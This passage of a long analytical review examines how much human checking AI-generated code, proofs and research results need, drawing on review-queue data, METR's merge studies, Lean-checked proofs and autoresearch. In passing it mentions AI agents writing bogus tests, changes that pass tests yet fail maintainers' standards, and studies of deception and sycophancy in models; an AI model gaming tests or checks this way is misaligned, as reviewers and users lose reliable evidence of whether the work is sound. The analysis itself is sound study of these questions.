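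The first two columns come from the Harvard study and the third from Faros. In the Faros data, the average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. If the 31.3% refers to the number of pull requests, part of the rise reflects the larger number of merges, and the unreviewed share grew by about 13%. Faros doesn't give the starting share, so the rise could be from 3% to 3.4% or from 30% to 34%, which would matter much more.

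Faros has no comparison group. Most teams' AI use was lowest at the start of the two years and highest at the end, so any other change during that time, such as layoffs or new reporting rules, looks like an effect of AI. Faros also published only the measures that changed significantly with AI use.

Some of the figures don't fit together. Faros reports 57.9% more incidents (failures in running systems) per month and 16.2% more merged pull requests per developer. If the number of developers stayed the same, that would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, but Faros reports 242.7%. The ratio of deleted to added lines supposedly rose to 9.6 times its old level. If teams used to delete more than about ten lines for every hundred they added, they would now be deleting more than they add, and their programs would be shrinking. The figures may come from different teams, or a few teams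 that started near zero may dominate the averages, so the direction of the changes is more believable than their size.

In 2025, Faros reported that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, and these figures are still widely cited. A year later, the increase in merged pull requests was only 16.2%. Faros thinks a review bottleneck now limits merges, but it warns that the two reports cover different companies and periods.

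DORA, a research programme at Google, relies mainly on surveys. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They concluded that AI makes strong organisations stronger and struggling ones worse. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the effect on delivery as higher throughput, often with less stability. According to *DORA 2026*, an article by the vendor Kodus, DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI follows a change through the whole delivery process.

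DORA and Faros broadly agree that teams deliver more and that more goes wrong, but they disagree about whether good engineering habits help. Faros found the same deterioration in strong and weak organisations over two years, and argues that surveys missed it because developers feel productive long before the incidents reach them. That criticism of surveys is fair, but Faros's method can't rule out the possibility that some other change affected all of them during those years.

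Jellyfish had earlier reported, in a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), that teams using AI merged more pull requests in less time. Fully autonomous agents wrote fewer than 0.2% of pull requests at that point, so the result mostly concerned tools that people steer as they type. Chen and Stratton, working with the same company's data, link the review bottleneck to agents. AI therefore does not necessarily slow down review. Steered tools may avoid the bottleneck because the programmer has already done much of the checking, line by line, before a colleague sees the code.

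### Pull requests that agents open themselves

At the companies Faros tracks, agents open fewer than 1% of pull requests without a person starting the process. Agent-written pull requests are easier to study on public GitHub. The largest collection, AIDev, contains more than 930,000. Votazz (2026), a blog, cites a study of AIDev in which 61% of the pull requests received no review before being merged or closed.

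Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined a smaller sample of 230 agent pull requests, all merged in May and early June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor.

Eleven minutes is enough to read a small diff. The person who started the agent may also have read the code on their own computer, which GitHub doesn't record, and a one-person project has no colleague to review the code. We can't tell how much review AI has displaced without the same figures for human-written changes in the same projects. But these figures do show that a project can avoid a long review queue by merging without a formal review.

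Many AI-assisted changes are never merged. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, and its main result is that AI-assisted pull requests merge at half the rate of human-written ones (Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). LinearB also sells tools for managing this process. For example, if teams merge 80% of human-written changes and 40% of AI-assisted ones, and somebody reads them all, each accepted AI-assisted change takes 2.5 reviews, compared with 1.25 for a human-written one. That's an upper limit, since developers drop some drafts before anybody reads them.

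When people do review agents' code, they look for more than bugs. One of the studies summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* analysed 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests, about six on each. Reviewers often asked for changes to documentation, structure and style, as well as tests and security. Automatic tests that only check whether the code works would miss many of these issues.

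### Google DeepMind and A Place for Mom

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. These findings don't measure how much checking people did, so they support Karpathy's argument less than they seem to. A person who tells an agent which of two designs to build is deciding what they want rather than checking code, and people may still review the other 12% of changes.

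Even if the 12% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.14 times faster. Progress in AI also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish, so even a large gain in coding might barely speed it up. The October assessment may already be out of date. In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

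AI agents wrote the Grace platform from the first commit for A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives. The platform has been in use since November 2025. According to AAIF, an industry group for AI agents, the team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them, or 81%. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, with stored project information and a structured plan. Several AI agents then reviewed the changes in a ten-stage pipeline.

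Ten months have about 217 working days, so the team produced about 16 pull requests a day and merged 13. One full-time person could have read them all at half an hour each, as in the earlier reviewer-queue example. The numbers therefore don't show that machines did checking that people had no time for. To judge that, we would need to know how many people worked on Grace, how long they spent reading, and how many errors turned up later.

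The platform's principal engineer, Austin Brown, calls one remaining problem "comprehension debt". An engineer can now finish in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the result well enough to fix it when it breaks at 2 a.m. In the delegation formula, this raises the loss from a missed error, because whoever repairs the code must first learn how it works, and that extra work doesn't appear in any review record.

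Neither organisation is typical. DeepMind has a large existing codebase, where a new change can break old parts, while A Place for Mom could design a new system around its agents. AAIF's article also advertises a conference talk by Brown, so it's unlikely to feature a team whose experiment failed.

### The cost to open-source maintainers

A company employs both the programmer who saves time and the reviewer who loses it, so it can tell the programmer to stop. Open-source projects let anyone use their code and propose changes, so they have no such control. A stranger can send a patch or a security report in minutes, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to find out whether it is any good.

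The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into many kinds of devices. The project paid rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported security holes. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the programme at the end of January 2026, after maintainers had spent more and more time on AI-written reports of holes that didn't exist. In 2025 he had praised a batch of real bugs that a researcher found with AI tools, and he did not object to AI as such.

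A bug bounty worsens the imbalance between generating reports and checking them. Suppose a report takes five minutes to generate, has a 1% chance of being right and earns $1,000 if it is. The sender makes an expected $10 per report, or $120 an hour. If the maintainers spend two hours checking each report, they need 200 hours on average to find one real vulnerability. Without a bounty, the sender has no financial reason to submit such reports, but a skilled researcher also has less reason to spend a week looking for vulnerabilities.

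Security reports are a particularly bad case because maintainers can't safely ignore one that looks wrong. Ordinary patches can wait, but they also show signs of strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that in a study of 294 repositories, the merge rate of one-time contributors ended up 18.18% lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without AI. The maintainers may have received worse patches or become more suspicious of strangers.

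Some projects have responded with written rules. In a separate study from the same summary, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. So most projects with a policy accept AI-assisted code but want a person who has understood it and will answer questions.

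The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* took a similar view. They didn't reject AI-written pull requests outright, but said their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that fit the project, evidence beyond the automated tests and someone to maintain the code later. These conditions move work back to the sender and make it harder for newcomers to contribute. In an older study of popular GitHub projects, casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors but wrote only 1.73% of the commits. A project that shut newcomers out would therefore lose little code in the short term, but it could lose some of its future maintainers.

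### What developers report

The most detailed survey on reviewing appears in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), by Newman, Bird and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The typical respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

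Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Pull requests were too large at least half the time, according to 47%, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI, compared with 13% who said less often. Respondents also reported a change in how often authors couldn't explain or justify their own changes, with 49% saying it happened more often than before and 26% less often. One interviewee complained that colleagues under pressure "want an approval, they don't want a review".

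Respondents saw no clear change in how often code lacked evidence of testing or broke the team's conventions. Pull request descriptions had improved, presumably because AI writes good summaries; 47% said missing context was now less common, while 20% said it was more common. These results make it harder to blame everything on careless AI use. Better descriptions also take away a warning sign, since a clear description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change.

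Only 9% of the people invited responded, and they compared their current work with their memory of work before AI. Developers overwhelmed by reviews might have been eager to complain or too busy to respond, so the survey could overstate or understate the burden of reviewing.

The survey and the company records seem to conflict on whether reviewers now read more or less carefully. Comments and requests for revision went up in the Harvard study, and Woodruff took this as evidence that people were reading more carefully, withdrawing an earlier claim that most teams rubber-stamp AI code. But 47% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Both can be true, because a reviewer who used to make four comments on a short diff and now makes six on a long one has done more work but covered a smaller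 share of the code. Some of the extra comments also come from AI reviewers. Settling the question would require a count of the errors that reviewers miss, which neither the records nor the survey includes.

Of the respondents asked, 78% said AI review tools had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said the tools had made their reviews faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. Overworked reviewers may be more likely to try the tools. The tools also create some checking, as 89% of those who saw AI comments on a pull request checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

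In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, addyo cites a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Only 48% of developers consistently checked AI-assisted code before committing it, and 38% found it harder to review than human-written code. The other 52% may include developers who check some of the time, and skipping the check can be sensible for a throwaway script. Many of the 62% who didn't find AI code harder to review may see no difference, rather than find it easier.

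In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% by how long AI code takes to debug. Both complaints are about flawed drafts, as was Karpathy's complaint about nanochat. The survey predates the agents that changed his habits in December 2025.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a more recent survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and the rest named another bottleneck or none. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey.

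Developers can also limit the time they spend checking by choosing what to delegate. In a 2025 Anthropic study, the company's own engineers said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, and kept design decisions and work that needed a lot of context for themselves. Most thought they could fully hand over only a small part of their work. This choice affects all the review times in company records. If developers first delegate whatever is easiest to check, the average review of AI code will be short at first and get longer as they hand over harder tasks, even if the models' code is no worse.

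## Case reports from AI-assisted research

Researchers can also delegate whatever is easiest to check. Karpathy did this in March 2026 with autoresearch, in which an agent changes a small language model's training program and a single score determines which changes are kept.

### Autoresearch

The project has three main files. The first prepares the training text and measures how good a trained model is, and the agent may not change it. The second defines and trains the model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-text instructions, which a person writes and revises.

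The agent edits the training file, runs it for five minutes and checks the model's score in "validation bits per byte", the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The agent keeps the change and builds on it if the score improves, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* explains that the comparison is fair because every run gets the same five minutes and the score doesn't depend on how a model splits text into units, so the agent can compare different model designs.

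Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy had already spent months tuning his training setup by hand, and in one night the agent found adjustments he had missed.

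A person spending ten minutes on each of the 700 changes would have needed 117 hours to judge them, nearly all of it on changes that didn't help. The score made this review unnecessary, because a bad change used only five minutes of computer time before being discarded.

Some checking remains after the loop finishes, because training involves random choices and the same program can score slightly differently on two runs. If none of the 700 changes made any difference and scores varied only by chance, an agent that kept every new best score would still keep about six changes. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to produce 20 kept changes, but a few of the 20 could be useless. Karpathy's test on a larger model is good evidence that the changes help as a group, but not that each one does.

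A person also has to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training, and bits per byte doesn't measure whether a change made the program harder to maintain. A person can easily look for such problems here because the whole program has only 630 lines, but leading AI companies' training programs are far larger. Karpathy expects those companies to let agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. Each larger test takes more computing power but is a better guide to whether an idea works at full size.

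Critics told Karpathy that he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, older methods for tuning AI models automatically. Kahn explains that these methods also run many experiments and keep the changes that score well, but they tend to choose changes at random or by imitating evolution, while the autoresearch agent can read papers and form hypotheses. So autoresearch keeps the older methods' automatic checking and adds an AI that generates better ideas to check.

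Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents could improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, soon tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight. Karpathy is less optimistic about work without such a metric. The Decoder quoted him as saying, "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

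### What a proof checker does

An agent can't improve a proof by following a score in this way, because a proof with one wrong step may prove nothing. But a proof checker can reliably determine whether the finished proof is valid. Lean, the checker in all the cases below, is a programming language in which a person or an AI defines the mathematical objects, states a theorem and writes the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check works the same way whether or not a person could follow the argument.

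Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how other mathematicians could check the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on the day it came out. On the morning of 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page paper about a proof found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland at MIT had compiled it before noon, which means Lean had found no logical mistakes. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

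Compiling doesn't rule out every problem. Lean could have a bug, or a file could redefine a familiar term. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "even" as "the sum of two primes", the conjecture would become trivially true and Lean would accept the proof. Other checks can catch these problems:

| What could be wrong | How to find out | Human effort |
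|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Compile the proof | Almost none |
| Lean has a bug that lets a false proof through | Compile it with independent versions of Lean | Setting up the check |
| The file redefines a familiar term | Run a "comparator", which looks for altered definitions | Setting up the check |
| The theorem isn't the one people wanted | Read the formal statement and its definitions | Grows with the length of the statement, not of the proof |
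| Nobody knows why the theorem is true | Study the proof | Possibly months or years |

Several people had compiled the Riemann proof by the end of the day, and one of them had also compiled it with a variant of Lean. The comparator took longer because it can't split its work across processors. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the proof had passed several independent checks by the next day, but nobody had a readable version. Alpöge's attempt to get one from Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages.

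Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript came out the same day and allows a rough comparison with a proof written by a person. It proposes a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it closely for months, and it had held up so far, but readers were still looking for gaps. Careful human checking can also miss errors for a long time. It took 14 months for another mathematician to find a serious mistake in the analysis of László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

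### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows in more detail what people still have to check. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether a row of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. A condition might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but under ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, there is some fixed c above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

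On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written refutation of ETH. Both give a method that takes about 2^(fn) steps, where f is a constant times log log n / √(log n). As n grows, f shrinks towards zero and so falls below any fixed c, which makes ETH false. But the theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof is for a slightly slower running time. In that version log log n is squared, but f still shrinks to zero, so the theorem that Lean checked also refutes ETH, although it isn't quite the theorem in the paper.

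Somebody then had to confirm that the formal statement matched what people meant by ETH. Anthropic had kept its statement file short so that readers could do this, but only AI models had compared the Lean proof with the paper. One day after the announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker running time. According to Novaknown, a volunteer, Totó Busnello, also read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

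Another gap was that the Lean proofs count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. At first, only an informal argument connected the two. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcement and published formal checks for both proofs on 6 November. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs and another agent approved part of the work, but some connecting steps are still in prose. Theorists know well how to translate between such machines, so the gap matters little for the truth of the result, but closing most of it took eleven days.

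Szeider also found that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and conditions, and no computer could ever store a larger input. The formula gives an idea of why. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, f is still about 0.97 for a million switches, so the method would save very little. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because ETH is about what happens as n grows without limit. But the algorithm doesn't help an engineer who wants to solve large puzzles faster, and finding that out takes a person, or at least a different check from Lean's.

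The published accounts give dates rather than hours of expert work, so these estimates are rough. Szeider needed at most about a day to check the statement, unless the documents arrived early. OpenAI's first version of the proof was "completely unreadable", according to a *Science* report that Novaknown cites, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. If five people worked on it full time, the rewrite took about 400 person-hours.

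OpenAI had also recruited the MIT theorist Ryan Williams and the two people who proposed ETH to study the result. They took no payment and said their involvement didn't certify the proof. A month later they had published no verdict. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. This saves OpenAI time but takes up the experts' time, just as a stranger's patch takes up the time of an open-source project's maintainers.

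Novaknown's statement on 28 November that no person had confirmed either proof makes the result sound shakier than it is. Lean has checked every step, and Szeider has checked what OpenAI's version states. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler follow-up proofs, which they could hardly have written without understanding the main idea. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed readers to another simpler refutation.

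The refutation also gave other researchers something to check. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Most of them prove that some problem must be hard *if* ETH is true, so they contain no mistake but no longer show anything about how hard the problem is. Fortnow points out that the problems may still be hard for other reasons, and somebody now has to find out which problems are.

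### A spanning-tree algorithm

A paper from the following month shows more clearly how researchers and an AI divided the work. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links a group of towns, given the price of each cable that could be laid between two of them. The new algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the input. Whether such an algorithm exists had been an open question for decades.

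Three researchers wrote that the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Aaronson wrote later in November that using AI this way had become standard.

This is close to the division of work that Karpathy described in June 2025, in which the AI generates and the human verifies. But Khanna and colleagues also simplified the argument, which makes it easier for later readers to check. Suppose simplifying a proof takes 40 hours and cuts the time each reader needs from ten hours to five. That saves time overall if the proof has more than eight readers, and a result like this will have far more. Most code has only one reviewer, so the same effort would usually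 take more time than it saved. Simplifying a proof also tends to expose mistakes, because you have to know what each step is for before you can remove it.

The model had come out in the middle of the month. Unless the three had early access, they got the ideas, checked them and wrote the paper in about ten days at most. So although verification was most of the human work, it didn't take long, at least for three specialists in the subject.

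### When the answer key is wrong

Outside mathematics, researchers more often check a result by comparing it with someone else's answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that such an answer can be less reliable than the AI's. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could do a typical one in a day or less without AI. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, and an author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it.

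The questions ask for numbers or other answers that are hard to guess, so a computer could do most of the grading. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. At first it seemed to have failed several more. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts about these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers were right in every case. After the final runs, they also found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had chosen.

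As models improve, a disagreement with the answer key is more likely to mean the key is wrong. Suppose 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model gets 2% of the problems wrong, independently of the key. The two will disagree on about 8% of the problems, and in about three-quarters of those only the key is wrong. With a model that gets 46% wrong, as one of the weaker agents in the study did, only the key is wrong in about one disagreement in fifteen, so it would make sense to trust the key without checking it.

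If an expert has to redo a day's work at $100 an hour to settle a disagreement, that costs $800, more than 300 times what Astra's attempt cost. Agreement is good evidence that both answers are right, because two separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong number. The evidence is a little weaker here, since some of the experts used AI to work out their solutions and may have repeated its mistakes.

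The kind of mistake also changed with the quality of the model. Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two of them used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and its errors were subtle. In one case it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those in the question. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, which partly offsets the benefit of having fewer of them.

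A physicist doing new research has no answer key. Chandra and colleagues add that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked an interesting question about it and turned the question into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and when asked for new problems, they tend to focus on details a person might find dull. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with AI having solved famous problems in mathematics but not yet having made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own.

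### Research with a score and without one

Two AI alignment studies from August 2026 let us compare research with and without a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

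In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs. Humans would agree on an estimated 77%, and random guessing gives 50%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reports that two models scored near chance and Astra below it.

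With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model's judgment is worse than a coin flip. The November results suggest that the models hadn't improved at this task, even though they had improved a great deal at mathematics and coding. The estimate for humans also shows how hard the task is. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, even a very good model can't get close to 100%.

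The two results are compatible because an agent that can score its results doesn't need good judgment about which ideas will work. It can try all of them and keep the best, as autoresearch did when it discarded 680 of its 700 changes. Bad ideas waste computer time but hardly any human time. If a single idea takes a team six months to test, somebody has to choose well beforehand, and models seem to be poor at that. So AI's advantage on the ten measurable failures may not carry over to long-term research agendas, even in the same field.

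A good score doesn't guarantee success either, as with the essays scored by word count. If a sycophancy test uses only history questions, a method for reducing sycophancy could score well and still leave the model flattering users about their business plans.

### How many results, and who referees them

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in one year, so the new annual rate is 16 times as high.

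djbinder found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, though people sometimes suggest it is. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample can be quick to check, like a single failing input that reveals a bug, but the other four-fifths of AI results presumably needed a proof that somebody or something had to check in full. Even a refutation can need such a proof. Running the new algorithm on a few puzzles wasn't enough to refute ETH, because the claim is about how long the algorithm takes on all of them.

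OpenAI released 712 papers on a single day, 6 October 2026, and many readers complained that they were badly written. If each paper took a week to check, one expert would need about 14 years of full-time work to check them all. But experts never checked everything that people wrote, either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits giving up on fully understanding several of the field's best-known proofs, and says that sometimes you have to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper. Fortnow also thinks AI helps, because a reader who gets stuck can now ask a model instead of the author.

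Trusting the authors works less well when no author has worked through the proof. Computer science conferences have started asking about this, and STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, requires authors to disclose how much they used AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, lists possible disclosures, from using AI to polish the prose to having it supply both the questions and the answers while a human author reads the paper and takes responsibility for it. Referees should look for errors however much AI was used, and Gasarch, who understands that disclosure will not count against a paper, asks what they are supposed to do with the information.

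One possible answer is that referees have limited time and need to know where to spend it. A paper in which AI only polished the prose has had at least one careful human reading, while one in which AI shortened the proofs may have a new gap in an argument that used to be correct. For this purpose, asking who checked each proof, and how, would be more useful than asking how much AI the authors used. A referee could then leave the steps of a Lean-checked proof to the computer and spend the time judging whether the theorem is the right one and whether it is new and interesting.

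The load on referees also depends on how many papers each researcher writes. Suppose every paper has three authors and needs three reviews. Each author then has to write one review for every paper they submit. If more people enter the field, there are more referees as well as more papers, so nobody has to review more than before. If AI lets the same people write twice as many papers, each of them has to write twice as many reviews. At eight hours a review, someone who goes from four papers a year to eight spends an extra 32 hours a year refereeing. That's less than one working week, so conferences could handle a doubling if authors did their share. A tenfold increase would add 288 hours, or about seven weeks.

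## Whether machines can do the checking

Those extra weeks of refereeing are for human referees. If machines could check papers and code as well as they now write them, Karpathy's bottleneck would last only for the short period when AI could write but not yet review.

### The case against reading every line

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, expects programmers to stop reading diffs, just as most have stopped typing every line. Martin reviewed code by hand for years but now follows a self-imposed rule not to read any of it.

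Tests, guardrails and monitoring replace reading the code. The guardrails are automatic rules that keep typical AI faults, such as duplicated code or bogus tests, out of the program. Several AI models then review each change. One gets only the diff, another gets the whole repository and a third gets only the specification, so they are less likely to miss the same faults. An agent fixes what they find, and the cycle repeats without a person starting it.

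Martin personally checks what the program does. For a service that reports live football scores, this means checking whether the scores match the game on the field, whether any passwords leaked into the logs and whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. Agents write the tests for these requirements, and Martin doesn't read the tests line by line either. But Martin writes the requirements and tries out the finished program.

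StrongDM already works without anyone typing or reading code, according to Willison (2026) in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*.

There is a good argument for working this way. Human review was never as thorough as people remember, and Martin recalls that most of it was about style preferences and egos. Programmers already depend on library code that nobody on their team has read. A bug also does less damage if an agent can fix it as soon as monitoring detects it. That lowers L in the delegation formula, perhaps for many bugs to below the 239 minutes above which reading the code was worthwhile in the earlier example.

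An agent can repair the code that leaked customers' addresses, but it can't undo the leak. A program that credits payments to the wrong account may not trigger any alarm. Martin concedes that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that some bugs will reach users, and he accepts this in exchange for speed. We can't tell from one programmer's experience how much harm such bugs would do at a bank.

Osmani (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Agentic Code Review*, using agents to triage batches of incoming pull requests on popular open-source projects. How much review a change then needs depends on its "blast radius" (what happens if it breaks), how long the code will be in use and how many people have to understand it.

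Suppose 40 changes arrive each day, eight of them are risky, and each takes half an hour to read. Reading all of them takes 20 hours, while reading only the risky ones takes four. But if the agent labels one of the eight risky changes safe each day, that change gets through unread, and nobody will notice unless they sometimes read changes labeled safe.

Osmani also cites a CodeRabbit study that found about 1.7 times as many issues in 320 AI-assisted pull requests as in 150 human-written ones. Logic errors were about 75% more common, and readability problems more than three times as common. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in such results. But if AI code does tend to fail in predictable ways, that also supports Martin's argument, because programmers can design automatic checks for those faults.

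### What passing the tests shows

METR has twice compared the results of automatic tests with the judgments of human reviewers. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's randomised trial. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those programmers had written for their own solutions, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR then read 15 of the attempts and found none good enough to merge without changes.

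Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but one of them still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes across all 15 attempts. That implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. So the tests did separate better attempts from worse ones, but repairing even the better ones would take a third of the time needed to do the task by hand. These are rough estimates, based on very few attempts and made by people who didn't maintain the projects.

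METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used actual maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

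METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The adjusted merge scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores across the five models.

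The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would turn the 50% in the example into anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, since they accepted only 68% of these changes even though the projects had already accepted all of them. An automatic reviewer that tries to match human verdicts will therefore sometimes be marked wrong because the person was inconsistent.

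Whether METR's results count against Martin depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. Some changes didn't fix the bug, and some fixed it but broke other code. Both errors reach users if a team merges whatever passes its tests. Other changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and these faults made up a larger share of the failures for later models. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality.

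METR suggested in 2025 that code quality might matter less if no person will ever read the code, but thought this somewhat unlikely because tidy, documented code becomes more useful as a project grows. Agents also have to find the relevant parts of a program before they can change it. To settle the question, researchers could have agents maintain two copies of a program for a year, one with human standards and one without, and count how often each breaks.

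The gap looks even larger when METR expresses it as a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was judged by the tests, but only about eight minutes when it was judged by the maintainers.

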